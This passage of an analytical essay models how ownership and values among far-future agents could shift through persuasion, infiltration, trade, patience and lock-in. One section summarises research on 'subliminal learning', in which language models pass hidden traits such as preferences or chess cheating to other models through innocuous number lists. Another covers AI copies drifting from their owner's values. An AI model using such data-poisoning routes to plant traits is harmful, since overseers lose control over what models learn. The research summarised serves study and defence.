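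A more hopeful view is that careful agents would converge on better values by arguing with each other. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes two ways this could lead to a very good future. Most agents might come to hold accurate moral views and act on them, or only some might, and those agents could then make deals with the rest. It considers the second more likely. Notes to a 2026 podcast from Forethought add that intelligent AI systems won't necessarily converge on good values, and that people might reject moral conclusions that seem strange and so lock in something mediocre. If there are no moral facts apart from what agents care about, careful reasoning might lead each agent to a more consistent version of its original values.

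### Refusing to listen

Many agents would have good reason to avoid moral arguments. An agent that wants paperclips would make fewer of them if someone persuaded it to want something else, so by its current values it should prevent that. It would still welcome advice on making paperclips. The owners most exposed to persuasion are those that think they might be wrong about what matters and want to find out. Selection could therefore remove open-minded owners even if they are the most likely to recognize a good argument.

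An owner that refused all messages would miss discoveries, offers of trade and warnings about attacks. Suppose that listening raises an owner's growth rate by 0.05 percentage points per century but also lowers it by 0.1 points because some territory converts to other values. The owner would then do better to refuse all messages. If a filter stopped nine-tenths of the conversions and let all the useful information through, listening would bring a net gain of 0.04 points.

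Advanced AI could make such filters practical. Today, a religious community that wants to protect its beliefs has to watch what its children read and whom they meet, and some children still leave. AI systems could check every message and supply books and teachers that never challenge the community's views. If the community's members also lived indefinitely, it wouldn't need to persuade a new generation.

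A filter still needs a rule for which changes of mind to prevent. A filter that blocks every argument that would change its owner's values also blocks the good ones, so the owner keeps any mistakes it began with. If the filter instead lets through arguments that seem reasonable, a skilled persuader can tailor arguments to pass it.

Persuasion's effect on the mix of values depends on how soon owners install filters and how persuasive their rivals are by then. Suppose owners close enough to talk freely take 100,000 years to shut out all persuasion. In that time, a value would spread from 1 percent of the territory to 2.7 percent at a net conversion rate of 0.1 percent per century, or to 99.6 percent at a rate of 1 percent per century.

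## Gaining control of a settled domain from within

An owner that filters every message can still lose its territory to a rival that gets inside unnoticed. Infiltration depends on the owner not knowing about it, whereas an owner knows when someone is trying to persuade it and eventually sees an attack by force. The Modern War Institute's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion* describes how hackers quietly gain access to a victim's systems, take control of them and use them for their sponsor's purposes.

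An intruder that works from within can arrive with almost nothing and grow by using the host's energy, machines and authority, whereas an invasion fleet has to carry its own fuel and weapons. The intruder therefore gains most where hosts are rich and numerous.

Suppose each attempt to infiltrate a host uses 5 units of resources and one attempt in ten succeeds. A successful intruder diverts 1 percent of the host's output for ten years before the host finds it. If the host produces 100 units a year, a successful intruder takes 10 units in total. That averages 1 unit per attempt, which is less than the 5 units each attempt uses. If the host produces 10,000 units a year, the average is 100 units per attempt. A richer host can inspect more thoroughly, so it remains a better target only if inspection doesn't improve in step with wealth.

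The number of hosts matters because an intruder can reuse the same method on every host that has the same flaw. If it uses 1,000 units to discover the flaw and gains 10 from each host, it has a net loss of 500 units with 50 such hosts and a net gain of 9,000 with 1,000. A thousand hosts with different designs would be much less attractive.

Both conditions become more common as a frontier closes. Early in a settlement race, hosts are few and poor, and an agent can take empty land without deceiving anyone, but once the frontier closes, the hosts own everything.

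### From entry to takeover

An infiltration has roughly four stages, and the owner has a different defense at each:

| Stage | What the intruder needs | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Something the host accepts, such as a machine, a program or a new member | Accept less, and test newcomers in isolation |
| Concealment | To look like an ordinary part of the host | Compare each part with a trusted record, using inspectors of several designs |
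| Growth | A supply of the host's energy, materials or authority | Account for all resources and limit what any one part can use |
| Takeover | Control of enough of the host's decisions | Require independent parts to agree, and keep a reserve that none of them controls |

An intruder becomes easier to detect as it grows, because it uses more resources and leaves more evidence. The owner therefore has several chances to stop it, but each missed chance makes the next stage harder to contain.

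The largest-scale example is self-copying probes, which Wiblin says an attacker would ideally hide inside an enemy's galaxy. There they could build weapons and strike at short range instead of across 2.5 million light-years. Suppose a probe weighs 30 grams, like the replicators in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, and the number of probes doubles every year. After 20 years there are about a million, weighing 31 tons in total. After about 83 years, if they have enough material, they weigh as much as Mercury. Light from the first probe's arrival would still not have reached a monitoring station 100 light-years away, so the owner needs monitors near everything an intruder could use.

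Wiblin thinks a galaxy-wide monitoring system could find and destroy these probes, but it would need enough spare capacity to work almost perfectly while lasers and projectiles were hitting it. An attacker needs few resources to send small probes in large numbers. If each probe has a one-in-a-million chance of getting past the system, an attacker that sends three million has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one inside.

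### Viruses that run out of hosts

The closest biological test of how scarcity affects intruders used phage lambda, a virus that infects bacteria. After entering a cell, the virus may copy itself at once and burst the cell, releasing copies that can infect other cells. It may instead insert its DNA into the cell's own and lie dormant. The cell then passes on the dormant virus when it divides, and is immune to infection by other lambda viruses. The dormant virus can later become active and burst the cell.

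Berngruber, Froissart and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Virulence in Emerging Epidemics*, compared two strains of a virus that infects *E. coli* bacteria. The normal strain spreads mostly by lying dormant in cells, while a virulent mutant spreads mostly by bursting them. They grew the bacteria in eight continuous cultures. About 1 percent of the bacteria carried the virus at the start in four cultures, and nearly all did in the other four. The two strains began in a 1:1 ratio in every culture.

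In cultures that started with plenty of uninfected bacteria, the virus infected nearly all of them in about 10 hours. The virulent strain outnumbered the dormant one at first but began to lose ground after about 7 hours. In cultures where the bacteria were already infected at the start, it lost ground from the beginning. In a second experiment, with six cultures, the virulent strain's peak was lower when more of the bacteria carried a virus at the start.

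Benhamou, Blanquart and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of virulence in emerging epidemics*, later used the data to estimate how the strains differed:

| | Virulent strain | Dormant strain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of becoming dormant on entering a cell | 3% | 35% |
| Dormant viruses that become active each hour | 1.2% | 0.26% |
| New infections per infection when no other hosts carry a virus | 2.2 | 1.5 |

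The virulent strain infects more new hosts while uninfected ones remain. Once there are none, bursting a cell destroys the virus's host and releases copies that have no cells to infect. By these estimates, the ratio of virulent to dormant viruses then halves about every three days. The strain that can persist with the fewest uninfected hosts eventually wins.

The researchers controlled how many uninfected bacteria each culture started with, which shows that scarcity caused this reversal. Theory suggests the pattern is more general. According to *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of the field, models consistently predict that more harmful parasites do best early in an epidemic and less harmful ones later, provided that spreading faster means doing more harm.

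Late in the epidemic, the odds of finding the virulent strain were also about 4.6 times as high among free viruses as among those inside cells. An owner that judged intruders by the ones it caught entering would therefore overestimate how aggressive the ones already inside were.

This experiment supports part of the hypothesis that closure changes what selection favors. When free hosts ran out, selection shifted from favoring fast spread toward favoring quiet persistence. But the experiment compared two kinds of intruder, so it can't show whether intruders do better against owners. The hosts also had little time to adapt. In the second experiment, resistant bacteria took over part of the population in five of the six cultures after about 40 hours.

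An agent that plans could be virulent while hosts were plentiful and dormant once they became scarce. Even phage lambda does this in a simple way, since it is more likely to become dormant when many viruses enter the same cell, which usually means that uninfected cells are scarce.

### Parasites in computer memory

Researchers can use software to watch intruders evolve where none existed before. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with one program, 80 instructions long, that only copied itself. Random errors changed some of the copies. Once the memory was 80 percent full, after about 400,000 steps, the system began deleting programs, generally the oldest or those that made the most errors.

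Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps. The first kind was 45 instructions long and had no copying code. Programs could run each other's instructions but not overwrite them, so the parasite copied itself by running the copying code of a nearby host. It did its host no direct harm, but it competed strongly for space and time because it was smaller and faster to copy.

Some hosts later became immune, and a longer parasite then evolved that could infect them. Other hosts exploited the parasites in turn, since an intruder that depends on its host's machinery also gives the host a way to control it. When a parasite ran one of these hosts' copying code, the code replaced the parasite's record of its own location and size with the host's. From then on, the parasite spent its computing time copying the host. These hosts drove the parasites to extinction.

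Ray's parasites appeared after the memory filled, but his results don't show that scarcity produced them. He reports no comparison run without a memory limit, and the necessary mutations would take time to occur even without scarcity. The evidence is better that parasites need plenty of hosts. A parasite could find a host's copying code only within a few hundred instructions of itself, so when hosts became rare, most parasites failed and the hosts recovered.

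Parasites may also have kept stronger hosts from eliminating weaker ones. Ray had 20 types of host compete without mutations, and only 8 were left after 30 million steps. In another run he added a parasite, and 16 types, including the parasite, remained after 35 million steps. If the same happened among owners of territory, infiltration could slow the trend toward a few dominant types, though one pair of runs is weak evidence.

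*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share one memory, can overwrite each other's code, and try to make their opponents crash. In each round, the model repeatedly modified programs to find one that did well against all the previous winners.

Over 96 sets of rounds, winners tended to beat or tie a growing share of 317 human-written programs. Winners from separate sets also became more alike in how they performed against these programs, but their code remained just as varied. The programs that did best tended to run many processes at once while using little of the memory. An opponent had to stop every process to win, so running many processes was better protection than occupying a lot of memory.

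The size of the memory stayed the same throughout, so these changes result from a growing list of opponents and are not evidence about the effects of scarcity. Core War is also only a partial model of infiltration, because its programs win by destroying their opponents and have no owner to hide from.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

An intruder might also change an AI system through data that looks harmless. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a language model, the "teacher", to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that might refer to owls, then trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student began naming owls as its favorite animal, but only when both models came from the same base model.

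*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how one model can pass a preference to another through numbers. Instructing the teacher model to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student model that learns to imitate those numbers shifts in much the same direction, and if it is the same kind of model as the teacher, this shift also gives it the preference. Other kinds of models represent the preference differently, so the numbers don't have this effect on them.

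Later experiments confirmed the effect but found that it varies widely. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, trained a student on numbers from a teacher that favored Donald Trump. The student named Trump in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for a student trained on ordinary numbers. However, some students became less likely to name their teacher's favored animal, and one of the three models tested showed almost no effect.

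The strongest doubts about subliminal learning come from Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a common method that trains a small addition to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when it had the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13 percent when it had none. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also describes the effect as apparently brittle, but notes that hidden traits can spread through the choice of training data as well.

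When the effect occurs, it can transfer more than a preference. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number lists answered in French for 23.5 percent of such prompts, and never for prompts with men's names. In another test, training on number lists from a teacher that cheated at chess raised a student's cheating rate from 11 to 58 percent. In several experiments, transfer was stronger when students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next words instead of from the words it chose.

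Among advanced agents, this route would mainly threaten owners that run many copies of one design. A corrupted copy could pass its changes to the others through routine data. An outside agent of a different design couldn't do this directly, but if it stole a copy, it could alter that copy and use it to teach the others. Owners could limit the damage by using several designs.

### Why infiltration often disappoints

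Infiltration often achieves little in practice, although it is secret and indirect and so less risky than open force. Maschmeyer (2021) argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* that anyone who tries to gain influence this way faces a trade-off between speed, intensity (the size of the operation's effect) and control. Improving any one of these tends to make the other two worse.

An intruder that moves fast has little time to learn how the host works, so its actions are more likely to fail or have unintended effects. An intruder that aims for a large effect needs access to more of the host, which takes longer and makes discovery more likely. It also has to work through systems that someone else designed and can change, so its control is never secure.

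Maschmeyer tested this on cyber operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine and found that they were of limited use. In a 2022 article, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, Maschmeyer added that such operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. According to a Lawfare review of Maschmeyer's later book, cyber operations are often less effective than older forms of subversion, which face the same limits. The high failure rate of covert attempts at regime change fits this view. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objects that this low assessment ignores several key factors.

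The trade-off may be less of a problem for agents that can wait. A government usually wants results within a few years, but once unclaimed resources run out, an intruder could spend a million years learning how its host works. It could give up almost all speed to gain intensity and control.

However, waiting gives the host more time to find the intruder. Suppose a yearly inspection has a 0.1 percent chance of detecting it. The intruder then has a 90 percent chance of staying hidden for a century and a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, but only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. This assumes that the inspections are independent. If they all have the same blind spot, an intruder that stays within it could remain hidden forever, so the host should keep changing its inspection methods.

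### Who gains from reading code

Agents made of software could examine themselves in far more detail than any person or government can. Error correction against a trusted copy could catch even one altered instruction in code that should never change.

Comparing an agent with an earlier copy works less well if the agent learns. If a year of learning changes a billion numbers inside it, the comparison will reveal those changes but not which of them, if any, serve an intruder. The owner then has to work out what the changes do, and current methods allow this only partly. When Blank and colleagues undid the shift that training had caused in a student model, they removed more than half of the behavior linked to a particular trait. But they knew which trait to look for and had the original model for comparison.

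Checking the data before learning from it is harder still. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple program to tell a biased teacher's number lists from ordinary ones. Given one of each, it would pick out the biased teacher's list about 53 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. In Core War, a quick automated reading of a program's code explained 46 percent of the variation in the program's performance against human-written opponents. Such a reading would help an owner decide which programs to examine first, but it would miss too much to be the only defense.

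Intruders can also read code, so one that obtained a copy of its host could search that copy for flaws and rehearse the takeover in private. It could check its own copies too, which would make them easier to control. The intruder seems to have the advantage because it needs only one flaw that the owner has missed.

But the advantage can reverse as both sides improve. Suppose a host has 100 flaws, each side finds the same share of them independently, and the owner repairs every flaw it finds. If that share is p, the number of flaws the intruder can use is

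100 × p × (1 − p)

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws that only the intruder finds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 |

Better inspection helps intruders at first, because they find more flaws while owners still miss many, but it helps owners once both sides can find nearly everything. Agents at technological maturity would probably be near the bottom of the table, at least for code that stays the same. The result is less favorable to the owner if the intruder can search a stolen copy for a thousand years before the owner looks, or if the owner keeps adding new flaws by redesigning itself.

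The safest owners would therefore be those that rarely change, but they would be at a disadvantage if their rivals were still finding better ways to use their own resources. Infiltration could also select for values directly, because an agent that refuses to deceive can't use an intruder's strategy. It can still use every defense, though, so it would lose little territory by being honest if nearly all intruders fail.

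## How saving and trade shift ownership without conflict

An owner that nobody can conquer, persuade or infiltrate can still sell its land. In the earlier example, agents A and B held 61 and 39 of a region's 100 plots once it was full. Suppose both are perfectly secure, and every plot yields the same harvest each year forever. A values a harvest next year at 98 percent of one now, and B values it at 99 percent, percentages that economists call discount factors. Over all future harvests, a plot is therefore worth 49 times its yearly harvest to A and 99 times to B. If B pays A the equivalent of 70 yearly harvests for a plot, both are better off by their own standards, and B's share of the land grows.

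### Who keeps a share

In the 1950s, economists such as Milton Friedman argued that competition moves resources toward firms that act as if they maximize profit. Others later made the same argument about investors. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, worked out when the argument holds. They assume that total wealth stays within fixed bounds and that markets are complete, meaning owners can trade claims on every possible future event. Under these assumptions, an owner's long-run survival depends only on its discount factor (how much it values the future relative to the present) and the accuracy of its beliefs.

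The arithmetic is simplest for owners with logarithmic utility, who get the same satisfaction from each doubling of their consumption. Such an owner consumes a fixed fraction of its wealth each period, which is 2 percent for A and 1 percent for B, and invests the rest. If their beliefs are equally accurate, they earn the same return, so after t periods B's wealth has grown relative to A's by a factor of

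(0.99 / 0.98)ᵗ

| Periods | Growth of B's wealth relative to A's | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 39% |
| 100 | 2.8 | 64% |
| 500 | 160 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 26,000 | 99.99% |

A sells only about a quarter of a plot in the first period, but B overtakes A after 44 periods. The economist Thomas Norman shows that shares of consumption follow the replicator equation if utility is logarithmic and some further conditions hold.

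This is a problem for the hypothesis that shares stop changing once territory is easy to defend. In this model, A's larger starting share delays the outcome but doesn't change it.

Mistaken beliefs also lose wealth, because a mistaken owner makes bets that better-informed owners are glad to accept. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combine the two effects in a survival index. If β is an owner's discount factor, p the true probability of each outcome and q the owner's estimate of it, then

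survival index = ln β − Σ p ln(p/q)

The sum is zero if the owner's estimates are correct and grows as they get worse. Any owner whose index is below the highest one in the market eventually loses its whole share. Suppose three owners bet each period on an event that happens half the time:

| Discount factor | Owner's estimate of the probability | Survival index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 55% | −0.015 |
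| 0.98 | 50% | −0.020 |
| 0.99 | 60% | −0.030 |

The owner in the top row wins because its patience makes up for a small error in its estimate. Market prices then come to reflect that mistaken estimate. If owners with different mistakes tie for the highest index, none wins permanently, and wealth can keep moving back and forth between them.

Considering too many possibilities is also a handicap. Suppose two equally patient owners both learn the truth eventually, but one has more unknown quantities to estimate. That owner learns more slowly, and its share of the wealth shrinks toward zero. With one extra unknown, the ratio of the faster learner's wealth to the slower learner's grows roughly with the square root of time, so the ratio takes a hundred times as long to become ten times larger.

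In 1992, Blume and Easley compared fixed rules for saving and investing. The winning rule was to save at least as much as anyone else and to divide investments according to the true probabilities. *Evolved Preferences* (Hanson, 1997) applied this to the far future and predicted a population of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians" (Bayesians revise their beliefs by the rules of probability). The 2006 result supports the predictions of patience and accurate beliefs, but under its assumptions the degree of risk aversion doesn't affect survival.

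### When patience and accuracy fail

If markets are incomplete, an owner with accurate forecasts may have no way to profit from a rival's mistake. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two investors buy an asset that doubles their money each period, but one of them thinks it triples it. This optimist saves more because it expects a higher return. The accurate investor's share of their combined wealth falls from half in the first period to 2.5 percent in the tenth. If the accurate investor could bet against the optimist's forecast, the optimist's share would fall instead.

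Owners in different star systems might often be unable to make such bets, because they would wait years to learn the result and might have nobody to enforce payment. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) also considers whether transaction costs and concentrated ownership will weaken the case for markets in the far future.

Unlimited growth can also reverse the result. An owner whose satisfaction from extra consumption levels off slowly is more willing to wait for a richer future. Suppose A's utility is the square root of its consumption, while B's is still logarithmic. By Blume and Easley's formula, A wins despite its lower discount factor if total wealth grows by more than about 2 percent per period. This exception matters less once the frontier closes, because new territory can no longer add to total wealth, though new technology still could.

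An owner can also refuse to trade. If A lives on its harvests and never sells a plot, it keeps all 61 forever. Blume and Easley describe a related result by the economist Scott Condie about investors who judge every investment by the worst set of odds they consider possible. When total wealth carries no risk, such investors can decline every bet and survive alongside better-informed traders. When total wealth does carry risk, someone has to bear that risk and earns a reward for it, while investors who stay out lose their share.

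### Patience without a market

Refusing to trade protects an owner only if its resources renew. Suppose A and B each live on a fixed stock of fuel, such as the hydrogen in their stars, and never trade. With logarithmic utility, A again uses 2 percent of its remaining fuel each period and B uses 1 percent, so the ratio of B's stock to A's grows exactly as it does in the market. After 1,000 periods, B has about one part in 23,000 of its original fuel left, and A has about one part in 600 million.

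Reproduction can favor patience too. Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, modeled a population that grows until its environment can support no more. In the model, selection favors people who act as if they gave future generations the same weight as their own. They follow what economists call the golden rule, saving the amount that gives the highest consumption per person that can last indefinitely. Saving more than that would lower consumption in every generation, so selection doesn't favor saving without limit.

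The amount of work and saving that natural selection favors depends on the environment. In Collins's model, summarized in *Natural selection and saving*, selection favors people who save more in harsh environments, which also produce sparse populations with more capital per person.

Hanson expected agents that copy themselves to be more patient than people. He argued that sexual reproduction favors discounting the future by about half per generation, or nearly 3 percent a year if a generation lasts 25 years. Exact copying would remove this reason to discount.

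### Waiting for a colder universe

The most extreme kind of saving is to leave nearly everything unused until the universe is colder. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) proposed this as a reason why nobody has seen aliens. They call it aestivation, the biological term for staying dormant through a hot season.

Waiting helps because erasing a bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, so the minimum falls as the universe cools. Computers can avoid most erasures but still need some to correct errors. The radiation left over from the Big Bang is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and it will cool for another 1.4 trillion years or so, to a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. At that temperature, the same energy could power about 10³⁰ times as much computation as it can now. By this estimate,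 the mass of the Earth, converted into energy, could then power more computation than burning the entire observable universe today.

Almost any discounting would still make the wait unattractive. An owner would wait 1.4 trillion years for a 10³⁰-fold gain only if it discounted the future by less than about one part in 20 billion per year. Sandberg and colleagues reply that an owner could pause itself during the wait. If it discounts only over time it experiences, the gain would then keep its full value. They also suggest that slow projects such as interstellar settlement may select for patience, because impatient civilizations never finish them.

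A sleeping owner would have to leave machines behind to keep out rivals and to stop its own members from waking early and using the savings. The hypothesis therefore assumes that a civilization can hold its territory and has settled its internal disagreements.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that waiting brings no such gain while the universe still contains usable differences in temperature. Erasing a bit moves disorder somewhere else. Sandberg and colleagues assume that the disorder must go into the background radiation, which is why its temperature matters. But the universe is full of hot and cold objects, and an engine running between a hot one and a cold one can power the erasure and put the disorder into the cold one. Each bit erased this way uses up one bit of the universe's remaining order, whether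 the erasure happens now or in a trillion years.

According to Bennett and colleagues, waiting pays off only after a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every temperature difference within it. Suppose its matter is then at a uniform temperature ten times that of the background. By their formula, waiting until the background is a hundred times colder would allow about 148 times as many erasures. Even this reason to wait disappears if the civilization can still find spare matter to build containers, because it could trap some of the background radiation in them and put disorder there. A cooling universe therefore gives owners an extra reason to take matter, including matter that seems useless.

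The rebuttal removes the case for a huge reward from sleeping, but owners that use their fuel slowly would still hold a growing share of what is left. Bennett and colleagues also acknowledge that their model is crude, and they aren't sure waiting would be worthwhile even at the very end.

### Trade between different values

Agents can trade because they want different things, as well as because some are more patient than others. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought's Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill imagine a majority that wants a pleasant society on a familiar scale and a minority that wants as much happiness as possible. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, both get nearly everything they want. The minority might reach this deal even if it started with a much smaller share.

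Both sides gain, but trade has moved almost all the territory to the group whose wants are harder to satisfy. Someone who only counted galaxies would conclude that the majority's values had lost, even though the majority got what it wanted.

Owners can also gain by sharing resources. Suppose two groups each control half the resources, and one cares only about bliss while the other cares about wisdom. If they stay apart, each gets half the value it could get from the whole. If a joint society of blissful and wise minds would achieve 90 percent of that full value by both groups' standards, they should pool everything.

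The gains from trade are small when each side wants as much as possible of something very specific. A utilitarian and a paperclip maximizer have little to offer each other if the arrangement of matter that is best for happiness differs from the one that is best for paperclips. Even similar values can be hard to combine. Two groups that worship different gods may gain less from trading with each other than either would from trading with a group that cares mainly about nature.

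The timing of trade also matters. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that contains the essay, mostly considers bargaining before widespread space settlement, when groups could trade claims on galaxies that nobody has reached. Later, distance may make goods too expensive to import, and owners may have become so rich that they have satisfied all their modest wants and care only about having more.

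Agents can exploit these differences in values by making threats. If Bob hates cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't mind it, Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob pays. She can carry out this threat inside her own borders without attacking Bob, so his military defenses don't help.

Even a few such threats could ruin a good future. Suppose owners spend 1 percent of all resources on carrying them out. If bad outcomes count as much as good ones, the future loses about 2 percent of its value. If they count a hundred times as much, the harm outweighs everything good in the other 99 percent. Owners that refuse to make threats could also lose most of their resources to those that make them, even if nobody ever carries one out. Laws might help, but Forethought doubts it would be easy to define which threats to ban, and says it hasn't studied the problem closely.

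### Whether patience can be copied

Blume and Easley note that markets respond to behavior, regardless of the preferences behind it, so A could keep its share by saving as much as B. But A prefers to consume sooner. With logarithmic utility, copying B's saving rate would be as bad for A, by its own standards, as losing 18 percent of its consumption in every period. A also can't copy B for a while and then enjoy the results, because it would start losing share again as soon as it saved less than B. In a race for galaxies, by contrast, an agent could copy its rival for a while and then pursue its own aims, and carrying the instructions for those aims might slow its probe by only a trillionth.

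Real impatience is therefore a value, and selection against it can change what owners want. For example, this selection would disfavor owners that care mainly about people alive today. But it can't favor one owner over another when both care about the distant future as much as the present, even if one wants happiness and the other wants paperclips.

Even a patient owner may use its resources early if it fears losing them. Better defenses can remove that fear without changing the owner's values. An owner may also discount the future because it doubts that its successors will share its aims. If the chance of losing those aims is 1 percent per period, a perfectly patient owner should plan as if its discount factor were 0.99.

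## Whether values stay fixed, drift or are selected

Values stay fixed if owners copy them perfectly, and drift if copying introduces random errors. An owner whose aims have a 1 percent chance of changing in each period has about one chance in 23,000 of still holding them after 1,000 periods. It might keep all its territory but use it for something it once opposed. Selection acts on values if some help their holders gain or keep territory, or are harder to change than others.

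### How little variation selection needs

Selection requires differences between owners, but a small difference found in very few of them can be enough. A value with a net advantage of 0.1 percent per century, as in the earlier example of persuasion, takes about 460,000 years to spread from 1 percent of the territory to half. Starting from a trillionth of the territory, it takes about 2.8 million years, only six times as long.

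Luck also matters when only one owner has changed. Suppose owners are replaced one at a time, and the changed owner is 0.1 percent more likely than any other to fill a vacant place. Among a million owners, its descendants have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of eventually replacing everyone, compared with 1 in a million if the change made no difference. Among 100 owners, the chance is 1.05 percent instead of 1 percent, so the outcome depends almost entirely on luck.

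An owner that wants to rule out selection has to prevent nearly all variation, which living things can't do. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper on whether natural selection will shape AI, report that DNA copying makes about one error per 100,000 letters. Proofreading and repair reduce the rate to at most about one in 10 billion. At that rate, a genome of 3 billion letters, about the length of the human genome, would still change about once in every three copyings.

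### Copying without errors

Suppose an owner stores its values digitally, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a change. If it makes a million copies in sequence, each from the one before, the chance that the last one matches the first is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 37%, where p = 1/1,000,000 and n = 1,000,000

Now suppose the owner keeps three independent copies, compares them at every step and replaces any that disagrees with the other two. An error gets through only if at least two copies go wrong in the same step. The chance of that is about

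3p² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

or three in a trillion. After a million steps, the values are still unchanged with a probability of 99.9997 percent. If a million owners each copy themselves once a year, the effect on variation is enormous:

| Copies compared | Chance of an error per step | Average wait for one changed owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One in a million | 1 year |
| 3 | Three in a trillion | 330,000 years |
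| 5 | One in 100 quadrillion | 100 billion years |

The owner has to make the comparison at every step. If it ran three separate chains of a million copies and compared only the last copy in each, at least two of the three chains would contain a change 69 percent of the time. The errors must also be independent. If a design flaw has a one-in-a-billion chance of altering every copy in the same way, extra copies cannot bring the error rate below one in a billion.

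Error correction stops new differences in values from appearing, but it also preserves the differences that owners start with. Several immortal powers with conflicting values could therefore still undergo natural selection, a possibility that a reader of Forethought's summary asked about. If A and B both copy themselves perfectly, and A's values help it take land from B, A's share grows until B has nothing left, and selection then stops because no differences remain.

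### The same words in a new situation

Storing values exactly doesn't settle how to apply them. Suppose a constitution gives every person an equal share of energy, and one citizen makes a million copies of itself. Someone has to decide whether the copies count as a million people or one, and that decision could determine who gets nearly all the energy.

A fresh copy of the original AI could review such decisions. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, compares this to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means. But the copy would know nothing about events since the original was created, so someone would have to brief it, and leaving out a fact could change its answer. Learning enough to understand the case would also make it slightly different from the original.

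*AGI and Lock-in* proposes a vote among many copies, which can make a shared misreading more likely to prevail. If each copy has a 10 percent chance of misreading what the founders wanted, a majority vote of three is wrong 2.8 percent of the time, and a vote of 101 is almost never wrong. But if an unforeseen situation makes the text misleading, so that each copy has a 60 percent chance of misreading it, a vote of three is wrong 65 percent of the time and a vote of 101 is wrong 98 percent of the time.

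Values may be easier to keep fixed once owners have settled all the territory and discovered nearly all useful technology. Owners should then face fewer situations that their founders never imagined, except for those that their neighbors create.

### The case for lock-in

MacAskill, building on *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, imagines a single dominant power that wants its constitution to last. It trains an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, then designs every military and police robot to obey it. The robots also stop anyone from building machines designed to obey anything else. Two rival powers could enforce a treaty in the same way, if each could verify what the other's machines were designed to do.

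A dictatorship might meet little resistance. MacAskill expects AI systems to make up most of the future population, and designers to choose those systems' goals. A dictator could then rule citizens who sincerely support the regime and need no surveillance.

Control can become permanent in stages. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to make itself secure for the next twenty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a government has a 90 percent chance of surviving its first ten years, a 95 percent chance of surviving the next twenty, and a 97.5 percent chance of surviving the forty after that. If the risk of losing power keeps halving as the periods double, the government has about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever. If the risk stays at 10 percent per period, the chance of lasting 20 of these doubling periods, about 10 million years,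 is only 12 percent.

Lock-in could still happen even though no regime has ever achieved it. MacAskill compares the past to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves wildly until it settles in one slot. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future might be, though he isn't confident that the events he describes will occur. Lock-in also allows limited change. A society could be locked into an endless cycle of booms and slumps, or keep its values while constantly improving its weapons.

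### Where new variation could come from

A large owner might contain many cooperating minds, some of which could begin to reproduce for their own benefit. Beren Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, calls this "mind cancer". Suppose one mind out of a trillion starts a lineage that grows by 1 percent a year. After 1,000 years the lineage has about 21,000 members, and after 2,300 years it makes up 1 percent of the population. An inspection every thousand years would be enough to stop the lineage if the inspectors could recognize it.

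Distance makes it harder to keep values fixed. Millidge points out that a pharaoh had to send out generals who might want the throne, whereas an AI could send a copy of itself. This could allow much larger empires than any in history. But a signal takes 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so distant copies would have to make their own decisions and might come to want different things. An owner that expected this would have less reason to send them. The most distant territory would then go to owners whose copies stay loyal, or to owners that don't mind disloyal copies.

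Owners that redesign themselves face the same problem with their successors. A careful owner spends resources checking that an improved version will share its values, while a rival that skips the check can use those resources to grow. Strategy-stealing doesn't remove the rival's advantage, because an owner that also skips the check risks losing the values it was trying to protect.

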